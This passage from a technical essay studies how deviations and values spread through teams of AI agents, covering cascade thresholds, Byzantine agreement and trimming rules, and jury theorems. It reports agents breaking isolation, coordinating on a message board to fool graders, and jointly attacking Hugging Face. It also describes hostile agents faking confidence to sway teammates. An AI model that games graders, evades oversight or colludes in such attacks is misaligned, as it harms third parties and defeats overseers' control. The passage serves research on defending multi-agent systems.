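The spread stops at the smallest q that solves the equation. If fewer than one ninth of agents (about 11 per cent) skip the check at first, that q is well below 1. When 10 per cent skip it at first, 22 per cent eventually do, whereas a starting share of 12 per cent spreads to everyone. The calculation assumes that an agent's contacts are rarely linked to one another.

Language models don't follow such a sharp rule, but their thresholds can be measured. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) studied 1,000 agents based on a small Mistral model. Each agent played a social media user trying to maximise engagement and decided whether to reshare a political post after learning how many of the accounts it followed had shared it. Two of the four posts were about migration, one was about defunding the police and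 one was about gun rights. An agent that declined got another chance whenever more of the accounts it followed shared the post.

Baumann and Starnini first measured a single agent's response to every combination of contacts and sharers, which took about two million queries per post. If f(m, k) is the chance that an agent shares on learning that m of its k contacts have, the chance that it has shared by the time m of them have is

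F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)]

An agent with a 10 per cent chance of sharing at each of five exposures therefore has a 41 per cent chance of sharing by the fifth. In the hospital, an agent that usually rejects advice to skip the check may still give in if it sees the advice repeatedly.

The measured responses closely predicted how posts spread through the full population, including the tipping points. In a random network with an average of five contacts per agent, a post reached at least half of the agents once an initial 6 to 21 per cent had shared it, depending on the post. In a network with a few highly connected agents, the range was 6 to 15 per cent.

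The prediction failed when Baumann and Starnini assumed that every agent responds the same way to a given fraction of sharers among its contacts, however many contacts it has. In fact, an agent almost never shared when 2 of its 10 contacts had, but it shared between 20 and 94 per cent of the time when 20 of its 100 contacts had. For the network with highly connected agents, the simplified version predicted that almost any starting fraction of sharers would set off a large cascade.

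These results cover one model, and the agents had no memory and could not take back a decision to share. In *ValueFlow*, agents' own leanings pull their scores back towards the usual level, but nothing does so here. A value deviation that leads to irreversible actions, such as placing an order without the check, would resemble sharing, while one that affects only how agents answer questions would be closer to *ValueFlow*.

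### How participation spread in July 2026

The largest known case of agents joining one another in harmful behaviour began on a message board that OpenAI's test agents, which were supposed to be isolated, set up in a software cache. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the period up to 13 July. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of agents' reasoning and actions.

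The agents had exercises in exploiting software flaws, and many of those who found the board had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. Over 50 agents joined the board within a few hours of its creation. They mostly discussed ways to fool the program they expected to grade them. Some agents became coordinators and assigned work. In a sample of 30 agents, nine had received an assignment that traced back to a single coordinator.

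On 11 July, one agent found a way into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and another confirmed it on the board. Hundreds then dropped other projects to join the attack. Of the 533 agents that had already used the board for at least four hours, over 90 per cent joined quickly, though some may have taken part only briefly. Newcomers joined soon after arriving. About 700 agents took part in all.

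A shared goal explains much of this. Many agents were already looking for ways to cheat when they found the board, and a general method would have helped all of them. METR concludes that the main motive for the attack was to learn how the grading worked.

Copying probably played a part too, since nearly all the agents joined after a success was posted. But the agents also learned from the post that the approach worked, which gave those with the same goal a reason to switch regardless of what others did. The coordinators' assignments had a similar effect. Separating these influences would require showing agents only how many others had joined, as Baumann and Starnini did with posts.

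The evidence that the agents' values changed is weaker. According to METR, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the board's research and because they were inclined to help their peers. Some also ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks. This might be loyalty they acquired on the board, but recruiters sought out agents with little of their budget left and told at least one that it had nothing to lose. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack also ran on a single internal research model, which may have been inclined to cooperate from the start. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, but the effects of training were outside METR's remit.

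Nobody measured the agents' priorities before and after they read the board. A direct test would give the same unrelated task to agents that still had the board's messages in their context and to copies that had never seen the board, then compare how they behaved. METR also relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and warns that these agents' summaries may have exaggerated how well the attackers coordinated.

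### Coordination on a public wiki

Another group of OpenAI test agents wrote thousands of pages on a public wiki for German-speaking software developers between May and July 2026. Lütje (2026), in *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, reconstructed the episode from the wiki's edit history and its log of page requests. He also reports that, according to OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident, unauthorised communication usually began when agents saved notes for later use, without intending to communicate.

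Within a day, the agents on the wiki converged on common formats for coordinating. Lütje looked at newcomers whose first page lacked a marker that others used. Of those who later adopted it, 40.2 per cent had previously requested other pages containing it, compared with 31.7 per cent of those who never adopted it. He first took this as evidence that the marker spread from agent to agent, then withdrew the interpretation. Agents choose which pages to open, and those inclined to use the marker may also be inclined to open pages containing it. The log can't always link a request to an agent, and it doesn't show whether the agent used what it requested. The agents also had similar prompts, so many could have arrived at the same format independently.

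The wiki is therefore good evidence that agents can quickly settle on conventions outside the laboratory, but it provides little evidence of how those conventions spread and even less about values. The agents mentioned their own termination in 537 edits but never discussed whether they were allowed to use the wiki.

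## Agreement rules that withstand faulty or hostile agents

So far, the purchasing agents' colleagues have been mistaken, biased or stubborn, but each has told everyone the same thing. A faulty agent may also tell one colleague to order gloves and another to cancel. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) studied this worst case for computer systems that must keep working when some of their components fail. They compared the components to generals camped around an enemy city, some of whom are traitors. A Byzantine agent may behave arbitrarily, including sending different messages to different agents. The other agents are honest, meaning that they follow the agreed procedure, though they may still be wrong.

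### Why one traitor defeats three agents

Lamport and colleagues reduce the problem to one commander who sends an order to several lieutenants. A solution must ensure that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order the commander sent.

Suppose a coordinating agent tells two buyers, A and B, either to order gloves or to cancel, and the buyers then tell each other what they heard. A hears "order", but B reports hearing "cancel". Either B is lying or the coordinator gave the two buyers different instructions. If B is lying, the coordinator is honest and A must order. Since A can't tell the two cases apart, it must order in both. By the same reasoning, B must cancel whenever the coordinator tells it to. If the coordinator is the faulty agent, the two honest buyers therefore do opposite things, and no procedure for handling the messages can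 prevent this.

To reach agreement despite f faulty agents, a team needs at least 3f + 1 members. A team of three can't reach agreement if one member is faulty. A team of nine therefore can't if three are faulty, because otherwise the team of three could succeed by having each member simulate three of the nine.

A fourth agent is enough to deal with one traitor. Each of the three buyers tells the other two what it heard from the coordinator, then follows the majority of the three versions, or cancels if there is no majority. If one buyer lies, each honest buyer still has two true versions. If the coordinator lies, all three buyers are honest, so they hold the same three versions and make the same choice. With more traitors, the buyers must also pass on one another's reports. Settling one order this way takes 9 messages among four agents with one traitor, but 3,609 among ten agents with three.

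Signed messages remove the limit. If nobody can forge a signature or alter a signed message unnoticed, A and B can show each other the orders they received. They then both see that the coordinator signed two contradictory orders and fall back on the same default. Lamport and colleagues' signed-message algorithm can handle any number of traitors.

### Agreement and validity

When agents hold opinions instead of passing on orders, the two conditions become agreement and validity. Agreement requires all honest agents to end up with the same value, and validity requires that value to lie within the range of their initial opinions. *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, 1986) studies agents that start with arbitrary numbers and only have to end up close together. This weaker requirement doesn't reduce the number of agents needed. Lamport and colleagues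 show that even if the generals only have to attack within ten minutes of one another, more than two thirds of them must be loyal.

Neither condition requires the result to be correct. If the honest agents' estimates of how long the gloves will last range from 20 to 30 days and the right answer is 12 days, every valid result is wrong.

### Dropping the extremes

Under plain averaging, one agent that never changes its opinion can draw everyone else to that opinion. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) analyses a rule that limits this influence. Each agent assumes that at most F of its neighbours are faulty. In every round, it drops the F highest opinions above its own and the F lowest opinions below its own. If there are fewer than F on either side, it drops all of them on that side. It then averages the remaining opinions with its own.

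Suppose an agent at 0.50 hears 0.45, 0.48, 0.55, 0.60 and 1.00, and F is 1. It drops 0.45 and 1.00 and moves to 0.5325, the average of 0.48, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60. Without trimming, it would move to 0.597.

The agent doesn't need to know whether a faulty neighbour sent the 1.00. If a faulty opinion above its own survives the trimming, the agent must have dropped F others at least as high. At most F − 1 of those came from faulty agents, so at least one came from an honest agent. The surviving opinion is therefore no higher than some honest one, and the same argument applies to opinions below the agent's own. Honest agents' opinions never leave the range they started in, whatever the network.

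A faulty agent can still influence where in that range the honest agents end up. Suppose ten agents form a complete network, nine honest ones start at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and the tenth always reports 0.9. Under plain averaging, everyone would end up at 0.9. With trimming, the honest agents settle at about 0.555, slightly above their starting average of 0.5. The influence can be greater in sparser networks. LeBlanc and colleagues note that in a 14-agent network they simulated, the faulty agent could steer the others to any value in the honest range by holding that value.

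Trimming also excludes honest agents that know something the others don't. If nine agents have read an outdated notice and put the probability that the supplier is open at about 0.1, while the tenth has last week's invoice and puts it at 0.95, the nine will drop the tenth agent's opinion in every round, because trimming can't distinguish a lone informed agent from a lone liar.

### The network that trimming needs

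Staying in range is not enough for agreement. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside its group. LeBlanc and colleagues and, independently, Nitin Vaidya and co-authors proved that trimming brings the honest agents to agreement despite up to F Byzantine agents if and only if the honest agents' network is (F + 1)-robust. A complete network meets this condition exactly when it has at least 3F + 1 agents, the same minimum as in the generals' problem.

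The condition prevents a group from discarding every outside opinion. In one of LeBlanc and colleagues' examples, eight agents form two groups of four, and each agent hears everyone in its own group and two agents in the other. If the groups start with different opinions and F is 2, each agent drops both outside opinions. The groups never agree, even though no agent is faulty and splitting the network would require removing five agents.

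Sparse layouts easily fail the condition. In a star with F = 1, each leaf hears only the hub and discards the hub's opinion whenever it differs from its own, so the leaves never change their opinions. In a ring of ten where five adjacent agents start at 0.2 and the other five at 0.8, each agent on a border discards the one opinion it hears from the other side, so the two groups never agree. The ring was the most reliable layout in Zollman's comparison, but it gives each agent too few independent reports to discard any.

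A developer doesn't have to connect every agent to every other, though. If each of ten agents in a ring hears two neighbours on either side, the network is dense enough to tolerate one Byzantine agent. Checking this means comparing 28,501 pairs of groups, which is quick for a computer, but the number roughly triples with each added agent. LeBlanc and colleagues knew of no efficient method for checking large networks and suggest adding agents one at a time to a smaller network instead. If faulty agents have to send everyone the same message, a network that tolerates F of them still does so after a newcomer joins, as long as the newcomer hears at least 2F + 1 existing members.

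### Opinions with several dimensions

Describing an agent's values takes more than one number, and the survey behind *ValueFlow* uses 56. If an agreement rule trims the extreme scores for each value separately, it can produce a combination that no honest agent would accept.

Suppose each agent has a view on how large orders should be and how strict the safety check should be, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Three honest agents start at (0.2, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.8). They disagree about order size, but all think that larger orders need stricter checks. A faulty agent keeps reporting (0.8, 0.2). If the honest agents trim each number separately with F = 1, they settle on (0.675, 0.325), which means fairly large orders with lax checks. Each number lies within the range of the honest agents' starting values, but the combination contradicts their shared view that larger orders need stricter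 checks.

*Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs* (Vaidya and Garg, 2013) therefore defines validity more strictly. The result must lie in the convex hull of the honest agents' opinions, the set of all their weighted averages. In the glove example, the hull is the line from (0.2, 0.2) to (0.8, 0.8). In the paper's own example, three honest agents each divide a total weight of 1 among three items, giving 2/3 to a different item and 1/6 to each of the others. Agreeing on each item separately could leave all three items at 1/6, for a total of one half instead of 1.

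In their solution, the agents choose a point that lies in the convex hull of every set of n − f opinions. Nobody knows which f of the n agents are faulty, so any of these sets might contain the honest opinions. In the glove example, only (0.5, 0.5) lies in all of these hulls.

Such a point is guaranteed to exist only if there are enough agents. If three agents' opinions form the corners of a triangle and any one of them may be faulty, the result must lie on all three sides at once, which is impossible. Tolerating one faulty agent in two dimensions therefore requires at least four agents. Vaidya and Garg prove that tolerating f faulty agents in d dimensions requires at least 3f + 1 or (d + 1)f + 1 agents, whichever is larger. The table gives examples.

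| Dimensions | One faulty agent | Two faulty agents | Three faulty agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 13 |
| 10 | 12 | 23 | 34 |
| 56 | 58 | 115 | 172 |

The ten purchasing agents could thus tolerate one faulty member when agreeing on at most eight values at once. These figures assume a known limit on message delay. Without one, agents can't tell a slow member from a crashed one. They can reach only approximate agreement, which requires (d + 2)f + 1 members. Hammurabi Mendes and Maurice Herlihy independently obtained similar results for this case.

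Even with enough agents, both pioneering solutions for delayed messages need computation time that grows exponentially, according to *Validated Byzantine Asynchronous Multidimensional Approximate Agreement* (Dotan, Stern and Zohar, 2022). Less is known about incomplete networks. *Iterative Byzantine Vector Consensus in Incomplete Graphs* (Vaidya, 2013) proves a necessary condition and a sufficient condition for agreement, but the two don't match in more than one dimension. *Improved Solutions for Multidimensional Approximate Agreement via Centroid Computation* (2023) relaxes validity, requiring only that the result lie inside a box. But if the box simply spans the honest agents' range in each dimension, it also contains the large orders with lax checks.

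### Do language-model teams beat the bound?

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report that teams of seven language-model agents kept working with six malicious members, beyond the classical limit of two. The teams answered ten arithmetic questions and ten questions about whether a request is safe to answer, all chosen because a strong model did well on them and a weak one did badly (GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example). With six malicious agents, 70 to 90 per cent of the teams' collective arithmetic answers were right, depending on how the agents were connected. On the safety questions, 90 per cent were right in a star network with the honest agent at the centre, but only 10 per cent with a malicious agent there.

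Most of the malicious agents' first answers in the arithmetic test must have been correct. Across all the agents, 63 to 71 per cent of first answers were right, and this figure could not have exceeded 14 per cent if the six malicious agents had always answered wrongly.

The result doesn't contradict the theorem either. With six traitors among seven agents, the one honest agent has no other honest agent to disagree with, and it can satisfy both agreement and validity by ignoring everyone. Lamport and colleagues call the problem vacuous in such cases. The theorem also concerns information that agents can get only from one another, such as a commander's order, whereas an agent can solve an arithmetic problem alone and check the others' answers against its own. Finally, the theorem gives the conditions under which a procedure works against everything a traitor might do, while the experiment measured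 success against particular behaviour.

Zheng and colleagues then built a rule that gives more weight to confident agents. In one version, a program learns from labelled examples which patterns of a model's internal activity go with correct answers, and uses them to estimate each agent's confidence. With this version, the group answered every question correctly in every layout, even though the six malicious agents were always wrong at first. But the program comes close to being an answer key, and it needs access to every agent's internal activity, including that of the hostile ones. In the other version, agents state their own confidence, and the group's answers to the safety questions were right only 20 to 40 per cent of the time.

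Agents can easily fake stated confidence. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested the stated-confidence rule with hostile agents that gave wrong answers and claimed a confidence of 1.0. They compared this rule with a filter modelled on trimming, in which each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself, drops up to F answers that it scores below its own, and revises its answer after reading the rest. Each team had seven agents and talked for six rounds, with F set to 3. The table gives the accuracy of the strong honest agents in complete networks before and after talking.

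| Questions | Strong honest agents | Hostile agents | Stated confidence | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (HMMT-25) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1 | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | Qwen3-4B | 1 | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
| Common sense (five sets) | Qwen3-4B | 1 | 53% → 38% | 53% → 56% |

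Every team with one hostile agent also had two honest members running a weaker model. On MATH-500, filtering raised the weak agents' accuracy from 42 to 55 per cent.

The filter limited the damage well, but it wasn't always worth using. On HMMT-25, the four honest agents were right every time before they talked, so a plain vote among all seven first answers would also have been right every time. That vote takes 7 model calls per question, while the filter takes 91.

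The trimming theorem doesn't explain these results. It requires the network of honest agents alone to be (F + 1)-robust, but Lee and colleagues counted the faulty agents too. On HMMT-25, the honest agents' network would have had to be 4-robust, and a network of four agents can be at most 2-robust. The filter works because the agents can judge mathematical answers, and Lee and colleagues say that it could fail if an overconfident agent scored correct answers below its own wrong one.

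A third design separates the agents that answer from those that judge. In Jo and Park's *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025), evaluators score each answer on five criteria, and a program combines their scores using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores. With a single criterion, this is the ordinary median. If three honest evaluators give a planted answer 6, 7 and 8 out of 20 and two accomplices give it 20, the average is 12.2 but the median is 8. The method requires signed messages and an honest majority of evaluators. Jo and Park report that it copes with hostile agents and selects better answers than voting on one leader's proposal. But most of their evaluators were much more capable models than those that wrote the answers, so some of the improvement may come from better judges.

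### Whether the premises hold for teams of AI agents

All these rules require a limit on the number of faulty agents, set in advance. If the limit is too low, the protection disappears. In the earlier trimming example, suppose the neighbour at 0.60 is also faulty and reports 1.00. With F still at 1, trimming removes only one of the two false reports, and the agent moves to 0.6325, above every honest opinion it heard. Setting F higher requires a denser network and discards more honest evidence.

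The theorems also treat the faulty agents as a fixed set, but their number may grow while the team works, because an honest language model may start to repeat a persuasive message it reads. More than half of the agents on the July 2026 message board joined the attack on Hugging Face, well over the one third at which the guarantees for unsigned messages end.

Trimming also requires opinions that agents can rank. "The supplier is open with probability 0.6" can be trimmed, but five paragraphs of advice about the safety check have no highest or lowest. A developer can have a model turn each paragraph into a score, as Lee and colleagues did, but a hostile agent could write a paragraph that persuades the scoring model or gives it instructions. Lee and colleagues tested only one other kind of hostile behaviour.

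Agents must also know who sent what, because F counts agents, not messages. In a shared store whose entries don't name their authors, one faulty agent can leave five notes that look like the opinions of five agents. A shared store has an advantage over private messages because everyone who opens a note reads the same text, but two agents can still read different texts if someone can change the note between readings. Lamport and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which two processors get different times because they read a clock just before and just after it advances. A store where agents can add signed notes but not change existing ones would solve both problems.

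### When every copy deviates in the same way

The limit on faults is most plausible when agents fail independently. If each of ten agents has an independent 5 per cent chance of deviating, more than three will deviate about once in a thousand cases. If all ten run on one model that has a 5 per cent chance of deviating, all ten will deviate together once in twenty cases.

Suppose that an update makes a model more willing to skip the safety check, and that ten copies now put their willingness between 0.78 and 0.82. They trim the extremes and settle near 0.80. They have reached agreement, and the result lies within the range of their starting opinions, so nothing in the procedure reveals a fault. If we count the deviating agents as faulty, all ten are, and the theorems promise nothing. (Whether agents' starting range is the right standard for values at all is a separate question.)

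Adding a few sound agents doesn't help. Suppose seven copies start at the deviant value of 0.8 and three sound agents based on another model start at 0.1, in a complete network with F = 3. In every round, the seven copies drop all three low opinions as outliers and stay at 0.8. Each sound agent drops only three of the seven high opinions, so it moves to 0.5 after one round, to 0.67 after two, and eventually to 0.8.

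Lamport and colleagues pointed out a hardware version of this problem. Their procedure guarantees only that all processors use the same input, which may be meaningless if it comes from a broken device, so they recommend several separate devices, such as more than one radar. An AI team can similarly use several different models that read different sources. To stay within the 3f + 1 bound when one model goes wrong, each model must supply fewer than a third of the agents, so a team needs at least four models. Ten agents could be split into groups of three, three, two and two. This protects the team only if the four models don't share the same flaw, and models trained on similar text may well share one.

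## Whether results about factual truth carry over to values

Agreement rules don't show whether a group that has agreed to skip the safety check has made an error. Judging that requires a standard from outside the group. A belief about whether the glove supplier is open can be checked against the facts. It is harder to say what determines how much an agent should care about safety compared with price.

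### Which results need a correct answer

Many of the results don't depend on there being a true answer. When agents repeatedly average their numbers, the consensus, each agent's influence on it and the speed of convergence are the same whether the numbers represent estimates of the glove stock or willingness to skip the check.

| Result | What it assumes | Needs a correct answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging agents agree, at a predictable speed | Fixed weights and a suitably connected network | No |
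| Each agent has a fixed share of the consensus | Fixed weights | No |
| Groups split into clusters | Agents ignore opinions beyond a set distance | No |
| Trimming extremes keeps agreement within the honest agents' starting range | A limit on faulty agents and a robust network | No |
| Deviations fade, or take over past a threshold | A stable response to what others express | No |
| Large groups average their way to the truth | Independent signals centred on the truth | Yes |
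| Rational agents eventually choose correctly | Signals that are likelier when one answer is correct | Yes |
| Agents that test options find the better one | Results that reveal which option is better | Yes |

Even where the answer is "no", a result applies only if the agents update in the way it assumes, and language models often don't.

Part of Golub and Jackson's wise-crowds theorem carries over to values. The theorem shows that if no agent keeps too much influence, the consensus of a growing group approaches the average around which the starting opinions scatter. The group reaches the truth only because the theorem also assumes that this average is the truth. If the agents' priorities scatter around the one that the hospital gave them, a large, balanced group will follow that priority more closely than a single agent would, but if an update has shifted all of the agents, the group will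 settle just as reliably on the shifted priority.

Similarly, the effective number of signals no longer measures evidence when the opinions are values, but it still measures roughly how many agents' starting priorities count.

Cascade results need more care when applied to values. Rational agents in a cascade copy earlier choices because they infer evidence from them, so one public signal can stop the copying. A team whose members copy one another's priorities out of conformity may look the same from outside, but the theorem doesn't imply that it would change course as easily.

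### The argument that values lack one

Jury theorems give conditions under which a vote is likely to find the correct answer. The oldest, proved by the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, shows that a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, if each voter is independently right more than half the time. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann write that the central philosophical commitment of such theorems is their reliance on facts about correctness. A sceptic can argue that values do not meet all the requirements of results that depend on truth.

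Results about factual truth carry over to values only if the correct answer exists independently of how the group decides. A sceptic about values denies that any fact, beyond what people happen to want, settles how many pounds a hospital should spend to prevent one torn glove.

For the results to carry over to values, the agents' opinions must also be evidence of the moral truth. A language model's priorities come from its training and instructions, which the sceptic argues would have produced the same priorities whatever the moral truth was. If so, pooling the priorities of ten agents provides no evidence about it.

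Agents that search, or that learn whom to trust, need feedback as well. If an unchecked order of gloves turns out to be sound, the hospital learns something about the gloves but not whether the risk was acceptable. Eger's agents can adjust their trust in one another only because they learn the truth about each topic after discussing it. Agents that discuss how much safety matters get no such feedback afterward.

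Some kind of feedback will usually arrive anyway, and the group may follow it. Siebenmorgen and Restrepo (2026), in *A Utility-Driven Bounded-Confidence Model for Opinion Dynamics*, point out that models of opinion dynamics don't typically assume that any opinion is preferable. They add a payoff U for acting on each opinion. When two agents within the confidence bound meet, agent i moves to

xᵢ + 2μ · Uⱼ/(Uᵢ + Uⱼ) · (xⱼ − xᵢ)

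plus some random noise, and agent j moves by the matching rule. The two opinions approach each other, but the one with the lower payoff moves further. If the N agents form a single cluster, the chance of finding their average opinion near x is eventually proportional to U(x) raised to the power N/(1 − μ).

In their main example, the payoff peaks at two opinions, and one peak is about 8 per cent higher than the other. With μ at ½, the formula implies that a group of ten will in the long run spend about five times as long near the higher peak as near the lower one, and a group of 50 about 2,500 times as long. However, the time a group takes to leave a peak grows exponentially with the group's size, so a large group that starts at the lower peak may stay there for a very long time.

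The group settles on the opinion that is rewarded most, which may not be the right one. If the hospital's software rewards agents for orders completed per hour, that opinion may be that the check is optional, and larger groups will settle on it more firmly.

### If moral questions have answers

The sceptic's opponents need to assume moral truth only in a minimal sense. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) uses such a sense, in which if gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that gender discrimination is unjust. Anyone who thinks that some things are unjust accepts truths of this kind. These truths don't have to exist independently of people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a norm constructed by a society can serve as the correct answer, as long as the society constructed it before the group decides.

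The opponents can also claim that agents have some evidence about values, because language models have learned from a great deal of human moral argument, in which people sometimes changed their minds for good reasons. If agents judge independently, each needs to be right only slightly more often than chance for the majority of a large group to be right most of the time. With 100 agents that are each right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time.

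If each voter is right only 45 per cent of the time, though, the majority is right about 16 per cent of the time. Estlund considers accuracy below 50 per cent a serious possibility, because people's views on an issue tend to be connected. Voters in a society with systematically racist or sexist views could easily do worse than a coin flip on questions about race or sex.

Schamberger (2021), in *The metaethical dilemma of epistemic democracy*, argues that parliaments disagree more than they would if moral facts were the same everywhere and members were better than chance at finding them. Under those assumptions, parliaments with hundreds of members would nearly always decide correctly, and so would nearly always agree with one another. In fact, they pass opposite laws on euthanasia, drugs and same-sex marriage, and often reverse their own laws after elections.

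Differences between countries could explain some of this disagreement, since a policy that suits a wealthy country may ruin an indebted one. Schamberger replies with a thought experiment in which British and American legislators get to know each other's countries and then swap seats for some years. He expects they would make many changes in their new seats, which suggests that the disagreement comes from the legislators as well as their circumstances.

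Schamberger's argument works against the claim that large groups are almost infallible. It is weaker against a version of the jury theorem in which voters share influences, such as evidence, concepts and methods, that help them on most questions and mislead them on others. In this version, larger groups are still more reliable, but their reliability can't exceed the share of questions on which the influences favour the right answer, plus half the share on which they favour neither answer. If each country's shared influences favour the right answer on 70 per cent of questions, independently of other countries, two very large parliaments will disagree on 42 per cent of questions. They could disagree this often even if each parliament does better than its average member.

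Copies of one language model are all influenced by the same training. Suppose that this training favours the right answer on 70 per cent of moral questions, and that each copy is right 80 per cent of the time on those questions and 20 per cent of the time on the rest. One copy is then right 62 per cent of the time overall, a majority vote of nine copies is right 69 per cent of the time, and adding more copies can never raise this above 70 per cent. If moral questions have answers, a vote among copies is a little more accurate than asking one, and almost all of the gain comes from the first few copies.

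### Taking another agent's word

Philosophers disagree about whether one should simply adopt another agent's answer to a moral question, even if that agent is likely to be right. Alison Hills argued in 2009 that someone who accepts on trust that an action is wrong may come to know that it is wrong without understanding why. Understanding, in her sense, includes being able to explain the verdict and work out what follows in similar cases. She thinks people should aim for this understanding, and that it gives them reason not to defer on moral questions even to a reliable adviser.

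Paulina Sliwa and David Enoch defend moral deference. Sliwa thinks asking for moral advice is ordinary and sensible. Enoch argues that if relying on your own judgment makes you more likely to wrong someone, you have no right to impose that extra risk for the sake of your own understanding.

A jury theorem can't settle this dispute, because it addresses only whether answers are correct. But the dispute matters for what agents should send one another. A purchasing agent that receives only the conclusion "small orders need no check" can't tell whether this covers a small order of surgical implants, while one that also receives the reasons can. Enoch's argument also depends on knowing who is more reliable. A developer can test how reliable agents are about facts by using questions with known answers, but to test them on values, the developer would first have to decide which answers are correct.

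### If the standard is what the hospital wants

A developer may be able to avoid these questions. Even if there are no moral facts, there are ordinary facts about what an agent's principals (the people it acts for) want. The hospital requires a safety check, and an agent that acts as if it didn't is mistaken about a fact that doesn't depend on the team. Instructions, past decisions and corrections by staff are all signals of what the principals want, and an agent can also get feedback by asking. On this view, the results about truth apply in full, and a message from the hospital's management can work like the public signal that breaks a cascade.

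This is the most useful reply for people who build such teams, but it covers only part of the problem, because an agent may know what the hospital wants and act differently. METR found that the agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face recognised that it was outside their task. Social learning could make every agent's beliefs about the hospital's wishes accurate while the agents' own priorities drifted, so a developer has to measure the two separately, by asking an agent what the rule is and then watching what it orders.

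Schamberger describes a related difficulty for theories on which a community's norms, or its majority, make a decision correct. Under such theories, he argues, we can't expect voters to be both competent and sincere. Similarly, a purchasing agent asked to vote on the check could report its own priority, or set that aside and estimate the hospital's. If some agents do one and some do the other, the result measures neither the agents' priorities nor their estimates of the hospital's.

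The principals may also want different things. The Stanford entry discusses voters who each judge what is best for themselves. Under suitable assumptions, their majority vote tends to find what is best for most of them, even though each considers only their own interests. If ten agents each buy for one ward, their vote could show which policy suits most wards. But the vote doesn't account for how much each ward stands to gain or lose. Suppose skipping the check saves six wards £100 each and costs the other four £500 each. The majority correctly identifies the policy that most wards prefer, but the hospital loses £1,400 overall.

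### If consensus itself is the standard

Another reply does not depend on there being an independent answer. Lehrer and Wagner (1981), in *Rational consensus in science and society*, use DeGroot's rule to say what people ought to conclude, with each weight representing how much one person respects another's opinion. They argue that refusing to average amounts to giving everyone else a weight of zero, which is dogmatic, so people who respect one another must accept the consensus that their own weights imply.

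*Resolving Disagreement Through Mutual Respect* (Martini, Sprenger and Colyvan, 2012) rejects this argument for factual questions. Only people who already accept the model have to express their attitudes as weights. One round of averaging may be sensible, but later rounds use the same information again, as happens in persuasion bias. The model also doesn't explain why people should take a weighted sum of opinions rather than, for example, a weighted geometric average, which multiplies them.

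They find the model much more convincing for values, where accuracy is not at stake. A weight can express how much one person cares about another's preferences. Repetition is then not a mistake, because people who want to agree still want to after one round. Their example is a group of friends choosing a restaurant. When one friend keeps insisting on Thai food, the others learn how much it matters to her and rightly give her more say.

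Martini and colleagues consider the objection that reaching consensus this way lets stubborn people control the outcome. If you split your weight equally between yourself and a friend, while she keeps 90 per cent of hers for herself, her view gets five sixths of the weight in the consensus, although you gave it only half. They reply that in practice nobody can tell unwillingness to compromise from a strong preference, and that respecting a friend means respecting both.

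That reply doesn't transfer well to language models. One agent may hold its position because a developer wrote "be firm" in its prompt, and another may yield because it responds to confident wording. A developer can check for these effects by varying the prompt. Such weights don't express concern for anyone, so they give the consensus no authority. The patients who will wear or be touched by the gloves have no weight.

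A deeper problem is that if consensus is the standard, a group that reaches consensus can't be wrong. If ten agents talked one another out of the safety check, skipping it would be correct. Estlund distinguishes two views of ideal discussion. On the first, an answer is right because the discussion arrives at it. On the second, the right answer is independent of the discussion, which is a good way of finding it but can still go wrong. Anyone who worries that a team's values might drift has to take the second view, at least about the values that matter most.

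A team can still act on a shared decision without treating it as correct. In Estlund's account of democracy, laws have authority partly because the procedure that produced them tends to do better than chance, and they keep this authority even when they are mistaken, within limits. Similarly, he argues, a jailer shouldn't release a convicted prisoner just because he disagrees with the jury's verdict. A hospital could tell its agents to follow the team's decision on an order while each records its own judgment. Martini and colleagues would call this a compromise, because the agents accept the outcome without adopting it as their own view. The recorded judgments would show whether the agents had been persuaded or had only complied.

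### If the standard is where the agents started

We can judge whether agents stay faithful to their starting values without a moral truth to compare them with, and the same is true of validity in agreement rules. Experiments on the spread of values already use this standard. It is practical because a developer can record the agents' starting values and compare later answers with them.

It also preserves the starting values, whether good or bad. If a team's original instructions ignored a risk to patients, the agent that notices the risk is the one that counts as deviating. The range of starting values can be a poor guide too. If one of ten agents starts out willing to skip every check, a group that ends up skipping half of the checks is still within that range.

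The choice of starting point matters as much as the measure. Suppose a developer compares each week's answers with the previous week's and ignores shifts below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a team's willingness to skip the check rises by 0.03 a week, it goes from 0.2 to 0.8 in 20 weeks without triggering an alarm. The Stanford entry's condition that constructed norms must exist before the decision applies here too, because a standard that moves with the group can't detect that the group has moved.

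### Averaging a rule with its exception

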